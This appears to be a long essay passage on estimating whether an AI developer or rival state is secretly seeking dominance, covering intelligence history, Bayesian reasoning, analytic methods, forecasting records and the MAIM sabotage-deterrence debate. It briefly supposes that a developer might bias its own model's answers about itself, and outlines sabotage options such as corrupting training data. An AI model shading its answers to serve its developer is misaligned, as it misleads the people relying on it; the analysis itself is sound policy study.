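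In November 1944 an American intelligence team called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were years behind in building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left when he learned there wouldn't be one. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

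The American error about Germany was smaller than the one about Iraq, because Germany had explored the idea of a bomb and the Americans were mainly wrong about how committed it was. Hitler might have won the war with a bomb, so it was sensible to start an American project in 1942 even if the chance of a German one was low. By the end of 1944 the original reason had gone, but the project had factories, a budget and other uses, and it continued. A government that began a crash AI programme because it feared a rival might likewise continue after learning that the rival was not racing.

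### China's "dark compute"

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than its public reports suggested (syndicated in The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, 2026). China's industry ministry had announced a national total of 1,882 exaflops for AI computing, more than 6,000 times the total for Chinese machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

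The article warned that the two numbers were not directly comparable. The ministry counted the less precise calculations that AI uses, and a chip can do many more of those per second. The article estimated that by the Top500's stricter standard, China's total would be 120 to 230 exaflops. That lowers the ratio from 6,000 to between about 380 and 730.

Most of the remaining gap comes from comparing different sets of machines. The ministry counted AI computing across the whole country. The Top500 ranks individual supercomputers whose owners choose to enter them, and China had stopped entering its best ones. Most American AI data centres aren't on the list either, so the same comparison would make the United States appear to have hidden computing too. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has roughly five times as much AI computing as China (quoted in Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*).

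There were better sources on China's AI computing than the Top500, which was never an estimate of it. Tao gives an earlier official total in a 16-bit format, in which an H100 chip does about a thousandth of an exaflop. If the ministry used that format again, its 1,882 exaflops equal about 1.9 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used demand for AI to estimate that China had the equivalent of between 558,000 and 2.8 million. Epoch AI's work on smuggled chips implies about two million at the end of 2025. The official number was therefore close to what outsiders already believed.

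Officials also disclosed the total, reporting 788 exaflops in June 2025 and 2,185 in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Computing power that nearly triples in a year deserves attention, but the government was not hiding the increase.

China had been keeping something back, though on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 its fastest machine on the Top500 list ran at less than 0.1 exaflops. *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* (Popa, 2026) reported that a Chinese supercomputer built without American chips took first place the following June, beating an American machine that ran at about 1.8 exaflops. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, had said in 2023 that China was withholding its most advanced machines, and he was evidently right. But a reader who remembered only "6,000 times" would have been far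 more alarmed than the facts justified, and might have taken the number as evidence of a covert AI project.

### How historians choose their cases

Historians study missed attacks because the attacks happened, so they can search the files for every report that pointed to one. They hear about false alarms mainly when these led to something dramatic, such as an invasion, an atomic bomb or a nuclear scare. Most false alarms end with an analyst quietly dropping a suspicion. Correct judgments get even less attention, particularly the judgment that nothing is going to happen.

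Famous cases cannot show how often analysts are wrong. Suppose an intelligence service judges 1,000 situations, 20 of which involve a hostile intention. It misses 5 of those 20 threats (25 per cent) and raises false alarms in 49 of the 980 harmless cases (5 per cent). A historian who picks the three most dramatic errors of each kind will write about three missed threats and three false alarms. The historian would have found three of each even if the service had missed 15 threats or raised 400 false alarms.

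Some cases are also hard to classify. A warning may lead the defender to mobilise and the attacker to call off the attack, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Israel's alarm in the spring of 1973 may have been correct about Sadat's intentions and wrong only about the date. Historians still disagree about Able Archer, and Miles notes that so few nuclear close calls are known that reinterpreting one changes our understanding of the overall record.

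Establishing that a suspected intention was never there usually takes extraordinary access. In Germany and Iraq that access came from military occupation, and much of the evidence about RYAN comes from the files of an East German state that no longer exists. If the United States had not invaded Iraq, many analysts might still believe that Saddam had been hiding weapons in 2003. Outsiders are unlikely to get such complete access to an AI developer. Someone who wrongly suspects a company of seeking dominance may therefore never learn of the mistake, because a company that doesn't want to dominate can look just like one that hasn't tried yet.

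## Turning the evidence into a probability

Analysts tend to overestimate a threat when they have just missed one, and can underestimate it after a run of false alarms. An observer can partly guard against both errors by writing down how suspicious they were at the start and how much each piece of evidence should change that. The resulting number may still be wrong, but others can see which step they disagree with.

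### One indicator

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI developer seeks dominance. The observer then learns that the developer is turning away paying customers to keep computing power for itself. Suppose also that 80 per cent of dominance seekers would do this, and 30 per cent of other developers.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers like this one, 50 seek dominance, and 40 of those turn customers away. Of the other 950, 285 turn customers away. So 325 developers turn customers away, and 40 of them, or about 12 per cent, seek dominance.

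Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the developer seeks dominance, divided by its probability if it doesn't. Here that is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. A starting probability of 5 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 2.7 to 19, which is a probability of 2.7 / (2.7 + 19), or about 12 per cent.

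The answer is low because other developers outnumber dominance seekers by 19 to 1. Although 80 per cent of dominance seekers turn customers away and only a minority of other developers do, the other developers account for most of the cases.

If the developer had kept serving everyone, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.7, and the probability would have fallen to about 1.5 per cent. This calculation is valid only if the observer would have noticed the developer refusing customers.

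The 30 per cent is an average over developers with different aims. For example, half the other developers might be profit-seekers, who turn customers away 10 per cent of the time, and half might be defensive racers, who do so 50 per cent of the time. If all the other developers were defensive racers, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.6, and the same indicator would raise a 5 per cent probability to about 8 per cent.

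### How well grounded the 5 per cent is

The starting probability, or prior, should come from a base rate if possible. A doctor can look up how common a disease is, but nobody knows how many AI developers have secretly sought dominance. The share of leading powers that tried to dominate their continent might be well above 5 per cent, while the share of large technology companies that tried to take over a government would be near zero. Neither group closely resembles today's AI developers, so an observer could defend starting from 1 or 20 per cent about as well as from 5.

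The prior also depends on the exact question. It is more likely that a faction within a company wants dominance than that the whole company does, and more likely that the intention will exist at some time in the next ten years than that it exists today. If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of seeking dominance, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 40 per cent. An observer could therefore be fairly worried about the industry while thinking that each company was probably innocent.

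### Five indicators that may be one

If the observer sees five indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, multiplying the five unrounded ratios together gives about 135. The odds become 135 to 19, which is a probability of about 88 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the indicators are independent once the developer's aim is known. This means that among developers who seek dominance, those who show one indicator are no more likely than the rest to show another, and the same is true among developers who do not seek it.

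A competitive race could easily break this assumption. Suppose every developer in a close race shows all five indicators and no other developer shows any, and that 80 per cent of dominance seekers and 30 per cent of others are in such a race. An observer who sees one indicator can then be sure of the other four, whatever the developer wants, so all five together have the same likelihood ratio as one, 2.7, and the probability stays at about 12 per cent. If the observer had already taken the race into account when choosing the prior, the probability should stay at 5 per cent.

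Real cases will usually fall in between. If the five indicators had two separate causes, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.7, the probability would be about 27 per cent. With three, it would be about 50 per cent. To judge how many separate causes there are, the observer can imagine that the developer is innocent and has shown the first indicator, then ask whether the second would now be less surprising. If so, multiplying both ratios in full overstates the evidence.

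Small errors in the likelihood ratio also compound when the observer multiplies the ratios for several indicators. If 50 per cent of other developers showed each indicator, rather than 30 per cent, five independent indicators would give a probability of about 36 per cent instead of 88 per cent.

### An insider's report and a search that finds nothing

One strong piece of evidence can outweigh several weak ones. Suppose an employee reports having seen a plan to shut down all rival AI projects. If such a report would emerge at some point from 30 per cent of dominance seekers and 1 per cent of other developers, the likelihood ratio is 30. Prior odds of 1:19 (5 per cent) then become 30:19 (about 61 per cent).

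That probability depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance of such a report about an innocent developer, which covers liars, people with a grudge, and honest employees who misunderstood a contingency plan. If the chance is 3 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls to 10 and the probability to about 34 per cent. American analysts underestimated the chance of a false report when they believed Curveball, the defector who made up a story about mobile weapons factories in Iraq. A second employee who heard the story from the first would add very little evidence.

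Suppose investigators search for a hidden project that they would have a 50 per cent chance of finding if it existed, and they find nothing. If every dominance seeker has such a project and nobody else does, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 1, so the failed search halves the odds that the developer seeks dominance. A probability of 5 per cent falls to about 2.6 per cent, and 61 per cent falls to about 44. If only 60 per cent of dominance seekers would need a hidden project, the failed search should reduce the odds by only 30 per cent, and 61 per cent would fall to about 52. Repeating the search with the same satellites would probably miss the same things, so the observer shouldn't halve the odds again.

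The table shows how the answers change with the prior.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 5% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator, or five with a single cause | 2.7 | 3% | 12% | 40% |
| Five independent indicators | 135 | 58% | 88% | 97% |
| One insider report | 30 | 23% | 61% | 88% |
| The insider report and a failed search | 15 | 13% | 44% | 79% |

An observer who starts at 5 per cent and sees five indicators could end up anywhere between 12 and 88 per cent, depending on what the indicators have in common. Reporting only "88 per cent" leaves out that assumption, which matters most. It would be more honest to report the range and say what would narrow it. Whether 12 per cent is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false suspicion and from ignoring a true one.

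### Heuer's matrix

Few intelligence analysts multiply likelihood ratios. American and British agencies instead teach analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Heuer designed to stop analysts from choosing a favourite explanation and then collecting support for it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps.

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently. Keep any that are merely unproven. Heuer's example is deception, which leaves little evidence when someone does it well.
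2. List the evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking how well that item fits each explanation.
4. Reword or merge explanations where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column, trying to disprove the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
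6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few items that decided it were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. Analysts who check for such evidence often find that most of the support for their favourite explanation fits the others too.

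Here is a matrix for an imaginary laboratory, with a minus wherever the evidence fits an explanation badly.

| Evidence | Dominance | Profit | Defensive race | Leading for safety | Keeping options open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a million chips | + | + | + | + | + |
| Turns away paying customers | + | − | + | + | + |
| Rejects an equal limit that all sides could check | + | + | − | − | + |
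| Continues an outside audit it could end | − | + | + | + | + |

The chips are consistent with every explanation, so the analyst removes that row. Each of the first four explanations has one minus, and "keeping options open" ranks first because it has none.

The hypothesis that the developer hasn't chosen a goal ranks first largely because it is vague. Such a developer might do almost anything, so hardly any evidence counts against the hypothesis. Bayes' rule handles this better, because an explanation gets little credit for an event if the opposite would have been about as likely under it. Heuer did warn that counting minuses gives only a rough ranking and that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide.

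*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives another example of what goes wrong. The usual method scores how well each item of evidence fits an explanation, from −2 to +2, but counts only the negative scores. An explanation that fits four items very well and one very badly scores −2, so it ranks below one that fits four items indifferently or slightly well and one slightly badly, which scores −1. The method also ignores base rates.

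Heuer suggests putting in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true, which would deal with some of this. These probabilities are used to calculate a likelihood ratio. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) goes further and replaces the matrix with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others. An observer could use one to show that a single race causes several indicators.

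### Experiments on the method

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether the matrix makes people fairer to evidence they don't like. Lehner and colleagues published the same experiment in a journal in 2008. Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, considered three explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and rated their confidence in each explanation after each round. Twelve of them used the matrix.

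The participants rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence supporting it, but they gave more weight to evidence that fit what they already believed. The researchers measured this by correlating confidence in an explanation with the ratings of later evidence for it. Among people who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without the matrix and 0.19 with it, a large improvement. Among former analysts, it was 0.18 without the matrix and 0.30 with it, but the difference was not significant. These subgroups had only five or seven people each. The experiment also could not test accuracy, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

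Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, so the answer could be calculated. Half the analysts had just been trained in Heuer's method and used it, while the other half worked however they liked.

If we treat the characteristics as independent, Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe a probability of 46 per cent, the Dengo 31, the Bango 15 and the Acanda 8. The characteristics favour Conda over Dengo by 2.25 to 1, but there are 1.5 times as many Dengo as Conda, so the final odds are 1.5 to 1 for Conda. The value of a piece of evidence depends on which tribes are being compared. Being under 40, for example, is nine times as common among the Conda as among the Bango, but equally common among the Conda and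 the Dengo.

Analysts using Heuer's method were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the others by 21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random answers would have been off by 33. The method helped analysts recognise which characteristics were useful, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work, so the two papers count as one experiment. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the instruction to rely solely on inconsistent evidence. Three trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. Thirty-six per cent of the trained group chose the right tribe, against 33 per cent of the untrained group. Training did get people to check their conclusions. Fifteen trained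 analysts asked how a change in assumptions would affect the answer, compared with only one untrained analyst.

Another experiment used a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons to test the version that Britain's Cabinet Office taught. It also found no significant reduction in confirmation bias. How credible participants found the information depended most on whether they suspected deception.

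These experiments are small, and the tribe problem is much tidier than a real case, but they are still a good reason not to trust a conclusion just because someone filled in a matrix. When judging an AI developer, I would keep the list of explanations and the check on key evidence, but I wouldn't count minuses.

### Averaging and coherent probabilities

Mandel and colleagues did find a way to improve the analysts' answers after collecting them. The four tribes' probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but on average they totalled 154 per cent for untrained analysts and 177 for trained ones. The researchers adjusted each set of answers as little as possible to make it add up. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers reduced it to 9, and most of the benefit of averaging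 came from the first few analysts.

Averaging random answers also reduced the error by a similar amount, so part of that improvement is less impressive than it sounds. But only the real analysts' averages got better at ranking the tribes. Someone who ignored all 12 characteristics and repeated the tribes' population shares would have been off by 9.5 points, about the same as the combined judgment of 50 analysts. The base rates happened to be close to the answer in this problem, but the comparison shows how much an observer loses by not having base rates.

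Three or more people judging an AI developer could easily copy the procedure. Each would separately give probabilities for all five explanations, making them add up to 100 per cent, and the group would average the results before discussing them. An observer who estimates only the chance of dominance may not notice that their probabilities for the five explanations would add up to, say, 170 per cent. Averaging will help less if everyone has relied on the same leaked memo, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

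### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Intelligence analysts can be very good at forecasting. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. A typical one gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent.

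The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The analysts could not have done this well by always predicting that nothing would happen, because the outcomes were fairly evenly divided. But the main results leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, which were too vague to score clearly. Including them with partial marks raised the average score only to 0.090.

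The analysts were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes could correct this by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by turning 75 per cent into about 90. It would be a mistake to apply the same correction to judgments of AI developers' intentions, because nobody knows whether the people making those judgments are too cautious or too confident. The formula would turn the 12 per cent in the worked example into about 1 per cent.

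Other forecasters have done worse. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes a study in which experts in 1988 predicted events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. The American intelligence community later sponsored forecasting tournaments to find out what improves forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy in those tournaments by 6 to 11 per cent, and that practice also helped.

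All these forecasters answered questions that could later be checked, mostly within a year or so. Feedback seems to matter. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* gives weather forecasters as an example of people whose probabilities are unusually reliable, and weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Someone who gives a 12 per cent chance that a laboratory secretly seeks dominance may never find out whether it does.

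Observers can get some practice by forecasting related questions whose answers will become known, such as whether a developer will end its outside audits by June or release its best model within three months of training it. A good record would show that they understand how the developer behaves, but not that their likelihood ratios are right, since those connect behaviour to an aim that nobody has confirmed.

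Analysts should also use numbers when they report a judgment. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that accuracy suffers substantially when readers have to interpret verbal terms. An official who reads that a developer "may" seek dominance could reasonably take it to mean a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance.

### Whether AI improves the analysis

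AI systems have become much better at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares them with superforecasters, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the models had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison used human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical adjustment because the models had answered different questions.

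Part of the test gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. The price is hard to beat because it already combines many people's judgments, so a system can do well on those questions by staying close to it. An observer of a secretive developer has no such price to start from, and a market on the developer's private aims would have no obvious way to settle the bets.

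Individuals' actions are particularly hard to predict. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises, because data were scarce and inconsistent and because it is difficult to model people whose intentions may be impulsive or deceptive. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better models don't supply records of past secret bids for dominance.

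AI can probably help more with collecting and checking evidence. Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect models to combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents into a single system that analysts can query. They ran a preliminary study of how much this helps, reported in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*. With such a system, a journalist or small research group could read every filing and job advertisement a developer publishes, which only a large agency could have done before. The system could also check that probabilities add up, or look for a common cause behind five indicators.

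Asking fifty copies of one model is a poor substitute for asking fifty analysts, because the copies were trained on the same data and will share many errors. A developer that secretly sought dominance would also have a motive to influence how its own model answers questions about the developer. Observers should therefore give the same evidence to models from several competing developers, and run at least one model on their own computers so that no developer can see the questions they ask it.

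## Deciding when to warn and when to act

If an observer estimates a 12 per cent chance that a developer seeks dominance, that is enough to justify asking the developer some questions, but not bombing its data centres. The probability needed to justify a response depends on the response's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent.

### Comparing cost with loss

Suppose a step costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a developer is making a bid for dominance. If the probability of such a bid is p, the step prevents an average loss of p × L. It is worth taking when that is more than C, which means

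p > C / L.

Meteorologists use the same rule to tell fruit growers when frost is likely enough to justify heating an orchard.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a rival state's successful bid for dominance would do everyone else 1,000 units of harm, and that the three steps would stop 5, 20 and 70 per cent of such bids.

| Step | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Probability needed |
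|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for disclosure of chips and internal AI use | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Stop chip sales until the state admits inspectors | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| Attack its data centres | 600 | 700 | 86% |

If the five indicators had a single cause, they would raise a 5 per cent suspicion to only 12 per cent, which under this rule would justify no more than a request for disclosure. If they were independent, they would raise it to 88 per cent, which would pass the test for an attack. The decision to attack could therefore depend on a guess about whether the five indicators had the same cause.

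Even at 88 per cent, the attack would be the wrong choice because stopping chip sales would produce a larger net gain. The attack would prevent an average loss of 616 but cause a loss of 600, a net gain of 16. Stopping chip sales would prevent an average loss of 176 and cause a loss of 30, a net gain of 146. If the attack also carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 10,000, the average loss it caused would rise by 1,000, and even certainty about the rival's aims would not justify it.

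The rule assumes that p is the probability of a bid that would succeed if nobody intervened, but a developer can want dominance without being able to get it. If only one in four developers seeking dominance would succeed, an observer who is 88 per cent sure that a developer seeks it should set p at 22 per cent. The rule also assumes that a step does the same harm whether or not the suspicion is right. That is roughly true of a request for documents, but attacking an innocent state starts a needless war and gives that state a reason to want dominance. Finally, the rule assumes that the observer cannot act later. An observer who expects better evidence next month should often wait, unless it could be too late to stop the developer by then.

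Warning someone can also do harm. Weak evidence is enough for an analyst to tell a minister privately that the chance a developer is secretly seeking dominance has risen from 5 to 12 per cent, because doing so risks little harm. A public accusation needs much stronger evidence, because it could ruin an innocent company or convince a rival state that an attack is coming.

### Deterring a bid by threatening sabotage

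The best-known proposal that depends on such judgments comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argues that the leading powers already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, because each could sabotage the other's project. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

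A state that wanted to stop a rival would start with espionage. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting the training data to make the finished model disappointing. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then strike data centres with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by burying its data centres, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers and disloyal insiders could still reach the machines.

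The proposal partly avoids the problem of reading intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether the rival controls it or loses control of it. Other states would therefore have a motive for sabotage even if the rival's leaders meant no harm. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. Outsiders would have to detect that activity rather than the developer's intentions.

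States would need to know what a data centre was doing before they sabotaged it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers. They also want rivals to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and to build large data centres far from cities.

Under the cost and loss rule, more violent responses require more confidence. Espionage requires very little. Covert sabotage requires more than it may seem to, because the victim may discover it and retaliate, or mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. Rivals may misread even a carefully limited response. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese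 team saw preparations for combat.

### Whether rivals can see enough

In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that the United States and China cannot observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress if better algorithms matter as much. Spies would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites, and a breakthrough might come too fast for them to report. Espionage could also provoke a rival, because a spy who can check its progress can often steal its methods.

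Arnold worried about both false alarms and missed threats. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project. If Chinese researchers found a much better model design, Washington might not notice until it was too late. A state that expected its rival to attack on a mistaken suspicion might also decide to strike first.

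In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, not a special weakness of MAIM. They expect states to spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, so they favor discussing limits and arranging inspections. They cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that threshold lies.

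Others are less sure that there would be time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, agrees that China could probably notice and respond to a takeoff lasting months or years, but adds that a large algorithmic breakthrough might take it by surprise. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis lists conditions for successful deterrence, starting with a red line that anyone must cross before taking the unwanted action. He thinks recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, in which case recursion would be too late a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could support earlier red lines.

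Any race would have these problems, but a state that plans to act on what it sees needs more accurate information than one that doesn't. The objection therefore still has some force against MAIM in particular.

Their reply is least convincing about fortification. They say that if a state hardens its project and refuses demands for transparency, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a state under threat of sabotage has an obvious innocent reason to protect its data centres. Suppose that 90 per cent of dominance seekers and 70 per cent of other states would do so. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, and a suspicion of 12 per cent rises only to about 15 per cent. An observer can learn less from a rival's preparations when the threat of sabotage is more credible.

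Some critics doubt that the threat is credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A few well-placed cyberattacks might delay a project for months, so MAIM does not require destroying every target. But a state that relies on delay has to keep finding and attacking the project.

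### RAND on preventive attack

RAND has also studied how likely such a war is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that push states towards preventive attack and ask how they apply to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent somebody else's.

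A state with a monopoly on the technology might start a preventive war, plausibly because it has already seen what the technology can do and may have new weapons that make an attack easier. Anyone worried about such a war should therefore watch the leading developer as well as its frightened rivals.

Leaders may also attack because of a false belief. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND's Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision makers believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. He writes that a developer can avert an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, or offering reassurance or rewards. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

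RAND found similar differences of belief in crisis exercises about the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted the US government to respond more aggressively, even though this would mean bypassing its usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought there was, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Better evidence about a rival's intentions would not have settled these disagreements, because they were about how much could be lost and how soon the government had to act to prevent it.

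Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, points out that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may make war more likely, but not telling them seems crazy. A warning can reduce this danger by including the reasons for doubt and easy steps officials could take, so that they don't hear only about the catastrophe.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a plan that depends less on judging a rival's intentions. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military uses of AI. It would aim to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Under the cost and loss rule, Rideout reduces the loss from a rival's success, so the same suspicion justifies fewer drastic steps. The preparations would also help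 against a danger nobody had suspected.

Rideout conflicts with MAIM because a resilient AI industry would be harder to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, and cite the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. If countermeasures can protect a country from a rival's superintelligence, as Fearon expects for nuclear forces, resilience is the safer choice because nobody has to attack on doubtful evidence. If nothing could withstand the leader, resilience might only delay defeat, and the case for stopping the leader's project early would be stronger.

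### How a hidden build-up can cause a war

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explained in *Known Unknowns* (2014) why uncertainty can lead to war even when both sides calculate carefully. In their model, one state can invest in a build-up that would shift the balance of power, and its rival can attack to prevent this. If the rival can see the investment and would rather fight than accept the result, the first state doesn't invest and there is no war. If the rival can't see it, the first state may be tempted to build in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without proof of a build-up.

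In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first state loses 15 by building up and gains 60 if nobody stops it, in which case the rival loses 100. An attack ends any build-up, and the first state loses 40 and the rival 30. The first state would always build if the rival could see nothing and never attacked. If the rival always attacked, the first state would not build, and the rival would then have no reason to attack.

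The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. The first state builds 30 per cent of the time, the probability (30/100) at which the rival is indifferent between attacking and waiting. The rival attacks 75 per cent of the time, which leaves the first state indifferent between building and not building. As a result, 70 per cent of attacks hit a state that has built nothing.

This gets worse when attacking does less harm to the attacker. If an attack lowered the rival's own payoff by only 10, the first state would build just 10 per cent of the time, and nine in ten attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro find something similar in their full model, where states are more likely to wage preventive war against a target that isn't arming when such a war is more effective. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

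Better observation can prevent the war without being perfect. With the original numbers, secret building stops being worthwhile once the rival has more than a 45 per cent chance of detecting it, even if the rival attacks only when it detects something.

The model supports part of each side's case about MAIM. The threat of sabotage can keep the peace when states can see what their rivals are doing, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but it can start a war when they can't, as Arnold fears. However, the model assumes that a rival would recognise a build-up if it saw one, and a rival can see a commercial data centre without knowing whether it is a threat.

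### Why leaders ignore correct warnings

Even a well-founded warning does little good if nobody acts on it. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, decision makers usually made the worst mistakes, rather than the people who collected or analyzed the intelligence. A leader may be too busy to read the warning or may have based a policy on the opposite view. A leader may also reasonably ask why this warning deserves more attention than last month's, which came to nothing.

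Betts thought reforms could reduce such failures but never eliminate them, because every remedy creates problems of its own. Analysts who always report the worst case will miss fewer attacks, but leaders will stop listening to them or wear out the army with alerts. If several agencies argue in front of a leader, the leader can side with the one that already shares his or her view. Appointing an official devil's advocate may become a ritual that everybody discounts. Betts concluded that states must expect some surprises and plan to survive them.

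When leaders ignore a warning, the analysts may be partly at fault, because some warnings are too vague to use. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) helps locate the fault by assessing a warning on three dimensions: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people were receptive. Each is a matter of degree, and a warning can do well on one and badly on another. The paper's examples are British warnings about COVID-19, warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

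The dimensions can also conflict. An analyst who waits for better evidence may give a more accurate warning, but too late. One who simplifies the evidence to hold a minister's attention may leave out the doubts.

### Ukraine in 2022

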